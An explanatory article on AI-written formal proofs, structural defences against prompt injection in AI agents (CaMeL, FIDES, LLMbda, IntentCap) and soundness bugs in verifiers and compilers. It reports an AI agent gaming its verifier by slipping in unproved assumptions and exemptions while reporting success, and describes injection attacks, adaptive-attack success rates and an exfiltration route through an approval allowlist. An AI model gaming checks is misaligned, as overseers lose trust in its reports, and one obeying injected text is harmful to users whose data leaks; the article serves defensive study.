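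In 2024, Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford proposed proof-carrying code completions, an early attempt to combine the two ideas. Under their proposal, a language model that completes a programmer's code must also supply a proof that the completion has a chosen safety property, and the programmer's own computer can check that proof. Their prototype used Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and focused on dangerous file operations.

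### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a far more ambitious project. Working with Theorem, a formal verification company, Anthropic used its model Claude to prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software.

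Somebody normally has to write down what to prove, which can take months for a large library. Anthropic and Theorem avoided this by using the fuzz harnesses that the libraries already had. A fuzz harness is a short program that takes arbitrary bytes and passes them to the library, so that a fuzzer can try millions of inputs and look for crashes. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the project turned each harness into a theorem:

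1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, an open processor design with a fairly simple instruction set. For C and C++, the compiler adds AddressSanitizer and a similar tool, so that invalid memory accesses and other undefined behaviour crash the program.
2. A tool combines the compiled program with formal definitions of RISC-V and of a Linux process, and produces the theorem that the program never crashes. Nobody writes any of this by hand.
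3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's small core checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it fixes the library. The tool then produces a new theorem for the fixed program, and Claude proves that one.

An agent could make the theorem easy to prove by removing most of the library's code. To discourage this, the project penalised changes to the code and gave credit for proving which inputs a change affected. Anthropic and Theorem also logged and audited every change.

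The project covered 239 harnesses. For every input smaller than 64 MB, each theorem guarantees that the program finishes normally, without a memory error, a failed assertion or an endless loop. This holds for every operating system response that the definitions allow and every arrangement of memory. Some harnesses check for more than crashes. For example, if a harness compresses its input, decompresses it and compares the result with the original, the theorem guarantees that they always match.

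Covering every input also makes up for a weakness of AddressSanitizer, which misses a stray write that lands in another object, as in the ImageMagick flaw. A fuzzer might try only inputs that cause such writes, but the theorem would still be false because some other input would send the write into unused memory and crash the program.

Claude's proofs are enormous, but nobody has to read them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives a typical length of 600,000 lines for a program with 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction. OpenNET and Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) both put the total at 180 million lines. That averages about 750,000 lines per harness, so some proofs must be considerably longer than the typical one. Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026)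 gives a total of a billion lines for the same project, which is hard to reconcile with the typical length.

Writing proofs with AI is still expensive. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text, and the next steps Lim and colleagues list include reducing the token cost of proofs and reusing proofs of code that several libraries share. Each compiled program currently contains its own copy of the parts of the C standard library it uses.

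Along the way, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers are unlikely to try. One was a buffer overflow in Expat, the XML library that Firefox runs in a sandbox.

OpenNET also reports two results that go beyond crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format matches the published standard. The project also produced a Rust interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal description of Python's behavior. That description could be wrong, so the project ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 differences were all due to known edge cases.

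### What the theorems leave out

The proofs cover compiled programs, so a compiler bug can't invalidate them. But Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most users have x86 or ARM processors and the standard library glibc, whereas the proofs are for RISC-V and a simpler library called musl. If the photo company used one of the verified libraries on its x86 servers, it would run machine code that no proof covers and have to trust its compiler again. The proof would still be good evidence that the library's C code contains no memory errors that the harness could trigger.

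*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) shows how much harder x86 is to verify. Before a simple C program starts its own work, glibc on x86 runs about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl on RISC-V. The string comparison function has 14 instructions in musl, but 316 in the glibc version that Leip's team had to verify. The team's first published proof covers a complete run of an x86 program, but it assumes a specific processor model and doesn't rule out a crash during glibc startup.

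The Anthropic–Theorem proofs also don't cover multithreaded programs, separately loaded libraries, or faulty hardware. The definition of the processor could be wrong too. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents verified xv6, a small operating-system kernel of 6,657 lines, in a proof of about 1.6 million lines. The project found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the RISC-V definition the proof relied on.

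Lim and colleagues object mainly to the harnesses, which programmers wrote for testing. In their example, a library's function for reading a data stream compares the requested length with the size of the whole stream instead of the part that remains. The harness opens a stream, reads from it once and closes it. The whole stream remains on a first read, so the comparison is correct and the no-crash theorem is true. But a program that requests 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream passes the comparison both times, and the second read runs 16 bytes past the end.

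Across 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs are public, the harness called an average of only 22.1% of the functions that the library offers to other programs. The figure was 6.5% for cJSON and 58% for zlib. These percentages probably understate how much code the proofs cover, because they count only functions that the harness names, not the functions those call in turn. But a harness that names every function may call them in just one order.

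Lim and colleagues propose a different kind of harness that reads its input as a list of operations and runs them in any order the library's documentation permits. AI agents wrote these harnesses for all 29 libraries, and on average they call 89.3% of the functions. Lim and colleagues have released the harnesses as a challenge and haven't proved them crash-free. That would be harder than for a harness with a fixed sequence of calls, where the prover can follow the program from start to finish. When calls can come in any order, the prover needs an invariant that holds in every state the library can reach, such as that the reading position never passes the end of the stream.

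The photo company needs to cover only its own use of the decoder. It could write a harness that makes the same calls as its server, in the same order and with the same settings, and reject uploads of 64 MB or more. A proof that the harness never crashes would rule out the caption attack. It wouldn't protect the key from a hostile decoder, though, because a program can open the key file and copy its contents without crashing. To prevent that, the company would need a sandbox or a policy like Necula and Lee's, which limits what the decoder may read.

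### Security software in Ada/SPARK

Claude had to prove things about code people had already written, which is often not in a form that makes proofs easy. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write new code together with its proofs in SPARK, a restricted version of the language Ada. SPARK's verification tool, GNATprove, computes verification conditions from the code and passes them to automatic solvers. The agents wrote encryption routines, including several designed to resist quantum computers, and software for secure connections such as TLS and SSH.

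An agent wrote the code, the specifications and the hints for the solvers, then ran GNATprove and tests and used the error messages to fix failures. Philipp supervised, chose between the agent's suggestions and reviewed the specifications, but wrote none of the agent's code or proofs. GNATprove proved all 49,280 conditions in a collection of 77,700 lines. About a tenth of them, 5,039, belong to a data structure that a person wrote.

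The conditions guarantee more in some parts of the collection than in others. For the hash functions, the AES cipher and a key-exchange routine called X25519, GNATprove proved that the code computes the right result. For the quantum-resistant encryption and all the connection software, it mostly proved only that the code has no run-time errors, such as overflows and out-of-bounds accesses, and a cipher can be free of those errors without encrypting anything.

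Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less labour than verifying the code by hand would have. The estimate rests on a single comparison. A junior SPARK developer spent about six weeks, or 240 working hours, on a comparable version of the quantum-resistant scheme FrodoKEM. Supervising the agent took about six hours, 40 times less. Including the time spent reviewing and preparing the agent's instructions lowers the factor to about 20. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative, and an experienced developer might have needed much less than six weeks. Still, FrodoKEM, another encryption scheme and the SSH prototype together took only about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in AI charges, so the saving would be large even if the estimate is several times too high.

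### Defects that escaped proof

GNATprove proved every condition it generated, and yet the collection contained serious mistakes.

| Problem | Why the proof missed it | What caught it |
|---|---|---|
| FrodoKEM always packed two bits into each number, though larger versions need more | The conditions covered only run-time errors | Official test values for the larger versions |
| SSH combined two pieces of data in the wrong order when making keys | Nobody had specified the order | The OpenSSH program couldn't exchange encrypted messages with it |
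| The agent told GNATprove to assume facts that it couldn't prove | GNATprove accepts assumptions | Human review |

The FrodoKEM mistake also passed the official tests for the smallest version, which does use two bits. The SSH mistake was even harder to spot. The opening exchange with OpenSSH, a widely used and independently written program, seemed to succeed because it didn't depend on the order. The failure appeared only at the first encrypted message. If Philipp had tested the agent's SSH code by connecting it to another copy of itself, both sides would have made the same mistake and the connection would have worked. The agent's own tests could have contained the same error.

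The agent cheated by using assumptions. While working on an encryption scheme called ML-KEM, it used a SPARK command that makes GNATprove accept a statement without proof, then reported success. Philipp forbade this in the agent's instructions, but the agent later began to mark parts of the code as exempt from verification, which had much the same effect. Philipp couldn't ban these exemptions outright, because code that handles network connections needs them. In Necula and Lee's scheme, a supplier can't cheat this way, because the recipient decides which axioms a proof may use and which code it must cover.

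Code that computes the right result can still leak a secret key if it takes slightly longer for some keys than for others. Philipp couldn't prove that this never happens, so the agents ran separate tools that look for timing differences and treated any they found as a failure. These tools can miss a leak. The Ada compiler must also be trusted, because GNATprove examines source code, whereas the RISC-V proofs cover the compiled program.

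None of Philipp's proofs show that the connection software keeps messages secret. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs of that kind for the code behind the messaging service Signal. Google DeepMind's agents proved several security properties of the compiled ARM code, including forward secrecy, which means that somebody who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages.

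In this system, people guide one agent in writing the specifications and then approve them. Other agents search for proofs, and the system accepts a proof only if the proof checker Lean confirms it against the approved specification. A prover agent therefore can't make its task easier by changing the specification.

The proofs are about 6.5 million lines long and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions that people have to trust. Those trusted lines are nearly as long as the photo company's decoder, so reviewing them is a substantial job. Other projects could reuse the processor definition but would have to write and review their own specifications.

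## Structural defences for AI agents against prompt injection

A prover can check a decoder because each of the decoder's instructions has an exact meaning. No exact description exists of what a language model will do with a given paragraph, so software built around a model needs other protection. Suppose the photo company gives its support staff an AI agent, a language model that can call tools. The agent can search the support mailbox, open files in the company's document store and send email. It works for the staff but has to read messages from strangers.

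Prompt injection is text in the data an agent reads that the model obeys as an instruction. For example, a customer's email might tell the agent to send the customer list to an outside address. The model receives a staff member's request and the email as one sequence of tokens, and it has learned to follow instructions wherever they appear. Parameterised queries prevent the equivalent attack on databases, but they depend on SQL's grammar. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that English has no such grammar. An agent that obeys the email is a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into misusing its authority.

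A company can try to detect malicious text, or it can assume that the model will sometimes follow malicious instructions and limit what happens when it does. A detector would have to recognise every possible wording, including text that looks like an ordinary office memo. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues for the second approach, in which the surrounding system treats the model as no more trustworthy than an operating system treats an ordinary program.

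### Detectors and trained defences against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Those rates came mainly from fixed lists of known attacks or from weak automated attacks. The paper used adaptive attackers, who keep changing the text in response to how the defence behaves. Ten of the 12 defences target prompt injection, and the table gives results for seven of them.

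| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |

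Spotlighting and sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2%. Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time on a dummy task and compares the tool calls. Attacks against it succeeded 76% of the time, and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. In a red-teaming competition, more than 500 people collectively found a successful attack for every scenario in a selected set, while an automated search succeeded on 69%.

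These attackers had plenty of computing power, and some could see a detector's confidence score. A stranger who sends one email to the support mailbox has neither advantage, so the rates overstate the danger from that email. But several of the detectors are public, so an attacker can practise on a copy. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having because they stop unsophisticated attacks with few resources.

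Even a low success rate is a problem if the attacker can keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding tasks. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred would succeed with probability

1 − 0.953^100 ≈ 99%

The real figure is lower, presumably because some situations are much harder to attack than others. It is still far too high for an agent that can email customer records.

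### The dual-model pattern

Willison proposed splitting the agent's work between two models. A privileged model reads the staff member's request and decides which tools to call, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers under names such as `summary_1`, and the privileged model can use these names without seeing the answers.

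Suppose a staff member asks the agent to send the manager a summary of the three newest emails. The privileged model fetches the emails without reading them, has the quarantined model summarise them, and sends `summary_1` to the manager. A malicious email can corrupt the summary, but it can't make the agent open another file, because the only model that reads the email can't call tools.

The pattern does not fully protect an agent when untrusted text supplies something more dangerous than a summary. For example, if the plan is to send a file to an address given in an email, an attacker can redirect the file by changing the address, without changing the plan.

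### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) closes that gap by tracking each value. The name stands for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", but these capabilities are tags on data, not the unforgeable references of the object-capability model. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, each tag records where a value came from and who may read it.

Suppose a staff member types "Send contract.pdf to the address Maria gives in her latest email." The privileged model turns this request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. In simplified notation, it might be:

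```python
email    = find_latest_email(sender="Maria")
address  = ask_quarantined("Which address does she give?", email.body)
contract = open_file("contract.pdf")
send_email(to=address, attachment=contract)
```

The plan is now fixed, and nobody has opened an email yet. CaMeL's interpreter runs the four lines in order and tags each result.

| Value | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `email` | Maria's message | Maria and support staff |
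| `address` | Maria's message, through the quarantined model | Maria and support staff |
| `contract` | The company's document store | Support staff |

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small Python function that takes the call and its tags and returns "allow" or "deny". Suppose the company's policy allows a file to be sent only to an address that the staff member typed or to someone who already has permission to read the file. The policy denies the last line, because `address` came from an email and Maria doesn't have permission to read the contract.

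If an attacker forges the message and fills it with instructions to send the customer list elsewhere, the quarantined model may follow them completely, but it can only return a different piece of text for `address`. No line of the plan opens the customer list, and the policy stops the contract from going to the attacker, whether or not the email looks suspicious. The photo service's secret key is also safe, as long as none of the agent's tools can open it.

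The policy also blocks the request when Maria's email is genuine, so the staff member has to confirm the address or type it in. CaMeL could have carried out the request "Send contract.pdf to maria@example.com with a summary of her latest email" without confirmation, because the staff member supplied the address and Maria is allowed to read a summary of her own message.

### FIDES and information-flow control

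CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, which labels data by source or secrecy and restricts where labelled data may go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe another system based on it, Microsoft's FIDES. When a program combines two values *x* and *y*, the labels of the result follow from theirs:

readers(*xy*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

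writers(*xy*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)

If Ann, Bob and Cy may read one document and Bob, Cy and Dee may read another, only Bob and Cy may read a text that draws on both. Anyone who could have written to either document could have influenced the text. Costa and colleagues base two main policies on these labels. The agent may take a consequential action only if trusted data led to it, and it may send information only to people who are allowed to read it.

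An ordinary agent gets stuck under the first policy as soon as it reads an email, because the email might influence everything the model produces afterwards. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted fields out of the planning model's context by replacing them with named variables. The model still plans one step at a time, instead of writing the whole plan in advance as CaMeL does. The conversation stays trusted until the model inspects a variable's contents.

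Sometimes the planner needs information from untrusted data to choose its next action. For example, a staff member might ask the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. FIDES can have a quarantined model answer only "yes" or "no", which gives the planner one bit of information. A choice from a list of eight actions would give it at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The attacker can influence which answer the planner sees but can't pass it a sentence of instructions. The meeting's details go to the calendar tool in another variable, so an attacker could still put a false meeting in the calendar.

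### Security and task completion on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for these systems, has 97 tasks in four simulated settings (office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack) and 629 test cases that each pair a task with an attack. When Costa and colleagues ran it with the model GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without its policies, and none against FIDES with its policies.

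This result slightly overstates the protection a company would get. Costa and colleagues labelled a type of field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so their labels covered every place where an attack could appear in the benchmark. A company has no list of the fields attackers will use, so it must work out which ones a stranger can write to.

The policies were expensive in completed tasks, even with no attack under way:

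| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary, with policies | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Averaged over the four settings, the ordinary agent's task completion rate fell from 84% to 42% when the policies were turned on, and FIDES recovered only 8 of those 42 points. Some of FIDES's failures occurred because GPT-4o mixed up variables. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) similarly predicts that CaMeL will lose fewer tasks as models get better at planning and writing code.

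Better models won't fix other failures. In about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, the right actions depend on what the agent reads. A typical banking task is to open a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES is designed to refuse to make a payment based on such instructions.

Narisetty and colleagues cite a published result in which CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injections of the kind it aims to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens. It is also much slower than a filter, which *ToolFence* (2026) attributes to writing the program, rewriting it after errors and making extra calls to the quarantined model.

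Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks and found a much larger loss than seven points. With no attack under way, CaMeL completed 67% to 71% of the tasks with its policies off and 37.5% with them on. Banking is a hard case because so many of its tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a document. A company whose staff mostly ask for summaries would see a much smaller drop in completed tasks.

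A flaw in AgentDojo also affects its figures for tasks completed under attack. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that AgentDojo sometimes replaces information the task needs, such as the details of a bill to pay, with the attack. No agent can complete such a task, however well it resists the attack.

### Adaptive attacks on structural defences

AgentDojo tests structural defences with attacks that predate them. The detectors also looked strong against fixed attacks, so Narisetty and colleagues argue that confidence in structural defences is premature until they have been tested against attacks adapted to them. They ran such a test on Progent, which checks every tool call against explicit rules. The check is deterministic, but a language model writes the rules and can loosen them during a task, and the adaptive attack targeted that model.

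| Mean over three settings | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did slightly worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that changing the attack to get past the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to follow it. They tried one hand-written attack on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with eight tasks per setting, and in the office setting no attack succeeded even without a defence. An attacker who put in as much effort as Nasr and colleagues might well do better.

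*AutoDojo* (2026) presents a benchmark that generates new attacks. Against CaMeL and another defence, DRIFT, these attacks generally succeeded a few per cent of the time or less, close to the rate for fixed attacks. This is encouraging, and there is reason to expect it from CaMeL, because more persuasive wording doesn't help an attacker unless the plan already contains a step worth corrupting and the policy allows the corrupted version.

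Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 pairs of tasks and attacks in the benchmark's banking setting and found that in 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the task. The plan alone stops these attacks, such as an attempt to steal money while the agent is only summarising transactions, so only the other 47 pairs test the policies.

### Machine-checked guarantees in the LLMbda calculus

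Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. One comes from a puzzle that dates back to the 1970s. Suppose the agent must not reveal whether a customer has a private album, and it runs this plan:

```python
a = True
b = True
if customer.has_private_album: a = False
if a: b = False
if b: send_email(outsider, "yes")
```

If the customer has a private album, the third line sets `a` to False and CaMeL tags `a` as secret. The program then skips the assignment on the fourth line, so `b` stays True without a tag and the email goes out. If there is no private album, the fourth line sets `b` to False and no email goes out. The outsider learns the secret from `b`, which CaMeL treats as public because it tags only the assignments that the program executes.

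A second leak is in the loop that requests a new plan when one fails, because that loop runs outside the tracking. Whether a policy blocked the last attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts could reveal the secret one bit at a time.

An email can't easily exploit the first leak, because the privileged model writes the plan before the email is read. The leak matters if the privileged model is faulty or hostile. Garby and colleagues designed the LLMbda calculus to provide a guarantee that covers that case too. It is a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label and every step of the program passes labels on.

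Their main theorem is a form of noninterference, which means that secrets have no effect on what an outsider can observe. Language models are random, so the theorem compares probabilities. Take two situations that differ only in their secrets, and let *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*) be the probabilities that an agent finishes with the public result *x* in each. The theorem says that there is a single function *ω* with

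*P*(*x*) ≤ *ω*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*) ≤ *ω*(*x*) for every *x*, and Σ *ω*(*x*) ≤ 1

If the agent always finishes, *P* and *Q* each add up to 1, so both must equal *ω* and the public result reveals nothing about the secret. If the agent sometimes fails to finish, *P* and *Q* can differ, and an outsider might learn something from whether a result appears.

The proof checker Lean has verified the theorem for every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. The interpreter that calls the model is itself written in Lean, and the proofs cover it. They don't cover the labels on incoming data or the checks inside each tool. If a programmer labels a stranger's email as trusted, the theorem still holds but doesn't protect the agent from instructions in that email.

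Strict rules would block the same useful tasks as before, so the language has an explicit command, `endorse`, that relabels untrusted data as trusted. A second theorem guarantees that endorsing data can't leak secrets, whatever the attacker writes. But endorsed data can still lead the agent to do the wrong thing, such as paying the wrong person.

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in this language and tested it on the banking tasks with three models. Without attacks, it completed 65% to 75% of the tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. The comparison is not entirely even, because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and may endorse data where CaMeL would refuse. With only 16 banking tasks, each completion rate is also uncertain by around 20 percentage points.

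Both successful attacks targeted the same task, in which the agent reads a file and makes the payment it describes. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Removing Randori's ability to endorse data blocks the attack, but it also prevents the agent from doing the task for an honest user.

### Comparison with an agent that never obeys

Noninterference is too strict for some agents that work as intended. Suppose an assistant answers every emailed meeting request with the owner's free times. A stranger who asks for a meeting learns something private, as the owner intends. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) therefore compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor (the software that allows or denies each tool call), but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted content.

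An agent is relatively secure if, for every pair of secrets *s*₁ and *s*₂,

the attacker can tell *s*₁ from *s*₂ using the real agent → some attacker could do so using the reference agent

A stranger's email that says "send your calendar" may make the meeting assistant reveal free times without a proper meeting request. This is acceptable under Dongol's criterion, because the stranger could have learned those times by asking for a meeting. If the assistant also has access to a password-reset code and an email makes it send that, the assistant fails the criterion, since no meeting request would have produced the code.

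Dongol checked 25 small example agents in the proof assistant Isabelle. Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text, fails because nothing forces the model to treat marked text as data. The dual-model pattern fails without tags but passes with CaMeL-style tags, as long as the attacker can't see the agent's requests.

Dongol also proved that an agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that secrets don't affect when the model obeys. The timing of the withdrawal is crucial because if the agent reads an email and then a secret before it loses the ability to send messages, the email can make it send the secret.

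Approval by a person has a similar weakness. Suppose a staff member approves "the next email", but the model obeys an injection before sending the planned reply. The injected email uses up the approval, and the planned reply never goes out. If the approval covers only the exact text of the planned reply, the agent can't use it to send anything else.

An agent that refuses everything meets the criterion, so somebody has to check separately that it is useful. Dongol gives a subtler case, in which the normal agent tells a stranger whether a guess at a secret is right. If the secret is a six-digit code, a wrong guess rules out only one of a million possibilities. Yet if an injection makes the agent send the entire code, the agent still counts as relatively secure, because for any two codes there is a guess that tells them apart. The criterion also covers only leaks, so it would not apply to an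 injection that made the photo company's agent delete an album.

### Tasks, answers and policies that remain exposed

Some requests, such as "Read this customer's email and do whatever is needed," effectively ask the agent to take orders from untrusted text. The right plan depends on the email, so no one can write it in advance. In the banking tests, CaMeL's privileged model handled a similar request by writing a plan that read instructions from a file and carried out whichever tool call they named. With the policies off, an attacker who controlled the file could then use any tool the plan could call, much as if the dual-model pattern weren't there.

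Systems can limit the damage from prompt injection by offering a short list of permitted actions or by asking the user to approve each action, but people who see approval requests all day tend to stop reading them. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem in the field, because nobody has a principled account of which ones an agent can do safely.

An attacker can also do harm without triggering a tool call. If a staff member asks for a summary of the week's complaints, one email could make the quarantined model report that the sender has withdrawn the complaint, or return an empty summary. The plan runs as written and breaks no policy, and the staff member closes the case. CaMeL explicitly excludes this kind of attack from its goals. A stricter policy could block the display of any text from an untrusted source, but the agent would then be useless for reading email.

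Finally, someone has to write the policies and assign the labels, and they can make mistakes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses 11 real attacks on agents and describes one such mistake in the coding agent Claude Code. The agent asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but its list of commands that needed no approval included `ping`, which tests a network connection. An attacker could use `ping` to steal a programmer's passwords by putting them in a server's name, because looking up the name sends it across the network.

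An agent's security policy has to change with every request because its job does, whereas a phone app does a fixed job and its developer can list the permissions it needs. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) proposes IntentCap, a system that decides which source may fill each field of a tool call. If a user asks the agent to extract tables from a PDF and file a report in a named code repository, the PDF may supply the contents of the tables but not the name of the repository. A language model drafts the permissions for each request, and a deterministic checker rejects any draft that goes beyond what the user authorised.

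In a replay of 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, IntentCap accepted no unsafe action. When Zheng and colleagues merged all the sources into one trusted pool, the checker accepted 94% of the events it should have denied, so keeping the sources separate matters. They haven't yet tested attackers who adapt to the labelling or to the model that drafts the permissions. The labels also depend on how people behave. If a staff member pastes a stranger's email into the request box, a system that trusts everything entered there will treat the stranger's words as the user's own unless it handles pasted text differently.

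## Faults in the compilers, verifiers and sandboxes themselves

IntentCap depends on its checker, just as the other methods depend on a compiler, verifier, operating system or processor. If one of these has a fault, a program can pass every check and still break the rule.

Even after the photo company translates its decoder into Rust, the decoder could leak memory if the compiler accepted code it should have rejected, if unsafe code in a library violated the safety guarantees it was supposed to uphold, or if the processor did something the compiler's rules don't cover. All three kinds of failure have occurred in widely used systems.

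### How the eBPF verifier works

The eBPF verifier decides whether the Linux kernel loads an eBPF program. It follows the paths the program could take and, at each step, tracks whether each register holds a number or a pointer, what range a number could lie in, and whether a pointer could be null. It should accept the program only if every memory access stays within bounds for every value in those ranges.

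Yu (2026) explains in *Evolution of Value Tracking in the BPF Verifier* that older packet filters needed less analysis because the kernel checked each read as it happened. Checking a program once, when it loads, avoids those repeated checks but requires reasoning about values that aren't known until the program runs. In 2014 the verifier could handle only constant lengths. It accepted a copy of exactly eight bytes into an eight-byte buffer, but rejected a copy whose length came from memory, even if the program had just confirmed that the length was between one and eight. Linux's developers added range tracking in 2016 so that the verifier could accept such programs.

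The first version of these ranges had a serious flaw: the verifier kept a single range for both signed and unsigned readings of a number. A processor can read the same 64 bits either way, so the bits for −8 also stand for 18,446,744,073,709,551,608. In Yu's example, a program makes an unsigned comparison that every number passes, then a signed comparison that only numbers up to 1 pass. After the unsigned comparison, the verifier wrongly ruled out negative numbers, so after the signed one it allowed only 0 or 1. The number could still be −8, which let the program write to memory eight bytes before the start of its data.

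The developers fixed this in 2017 by keeping separate signed and unsigned ranges. They have changed the design twice since then:

| Year | What the verifier records about a number | Values stored per register |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | A constant | 1 |
| 2016 | One range | 2 |
| 2017 | Signed and unsigned ranges, and any known bits | 6 |
| 2020 | The same, plus both ranges for the lower 32 bits | 10 |
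| 2026 | Two circular ranges, and any known bits | 6 |

Each addition let the verifier accept more harmless programs, but the new ranges had to agree with the old ones. The code that kept the eight range limits consistent grew to 327 lines. In 2026 Eduard Zingerman replaced them with two lines by treating the numbers as points on a circle, where the largest unsigned number sits next to zero. The range from −8 to 1 is then a single arc, whether the processor reads the numbers as signed or unsigned. Before Linux adopted the change, CBMC, a tool that checks C code against stated properties, had proved four of the basic operations on these arcs correct.

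### More than a hundred soundness bugs

A soundness bug is a mistake that lets a verifier accept a program that breaks its rules. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes several ways to look for such bugs with its Claude models. In one, Claude tries to write an informal proof that the software is correct, and any step it can't prove may point to a bug. Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, reports that this method found more than 100 soundness bugs in the eBPF verifier.

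One flaw in Linux's verifier, CVE-2026-98041, had been there since 2020. A valid pointer is never zero, but its lower 32 bits can be. The verifier applied the "never zero" rule to comparisons of only those lower bits, so it could accept a program with a dangerous memory read. Someone with an ordinary account on the computer could use this to gain higher privileges. Linux's developers have fixed the flaw and have been releasing fixes for others.

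Kernel Dispatch's *Linux mainline* (2026) lists 26 changes to the verifier from a single update in September, which illustrate some of the other kinds of mistake. It doesn't say who found them. Some flaws let programs use a pointer without checking whether it was null. Another let a program store an arbitrary number where the kernel expected a pointer. The possible consequences ranged from crashing the kernel to corrupting its memory and taking control of the machine.

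A hundred soundness bugs is an alarming number for the eBPF verifier, whose purpose is to reject unsafe programs, especially since people had been studying it for over a decade. But some of the bugs may let through only programs that do no harm in practice, and Antipov describes only CVE-2026-98041 as a way to gain higher privileges. The photo company's system-call filter doesn't depend on this verifier, because seccomp filters use the older and much simpler packet-filter language.

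Anthropic's project also found a flaw in Caliptra, an open-source hardware module that checks a chip's firmware before the chip runs it. An attacker who already controlled another part of the chip could replace the firmware between the check and loading. Caliptra's developers have fixed the flaw. RLBox guards against this kind of mistake by copying a value out of the sandbox before checking it.

### Safe Rust programs that read freed memory

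Claude also tried to prove that Rust programs without unsafe code are type-safe, meaning they never treat one kind of data as another. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude found several dozen counterexamples. One is a five-line program that reads memory after freeing it. The program starts to borrow an item in a nested array, then frees the inner array while still computing the item's position. Rust's rules forbid this, but the compiler doesn't detect that the two actions conflict and accepts the program.

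Rust contributors traced the bug to a test version of the compiler from April 2019, when Rust switched on a more flexible way of checking lifetimes. Like the additions to the eBPF verifier, that change let programmers write harmless programs that had previously been rejected. The bug was still open on 3 December 2026, and Faisal reports that Rust's maintainers have around 178 similar issues open. Nicholas Carlini, one of the Anthropic researchers, got experienced Rust programmers to confirm the example before he reported it, and more candidates await the same check.

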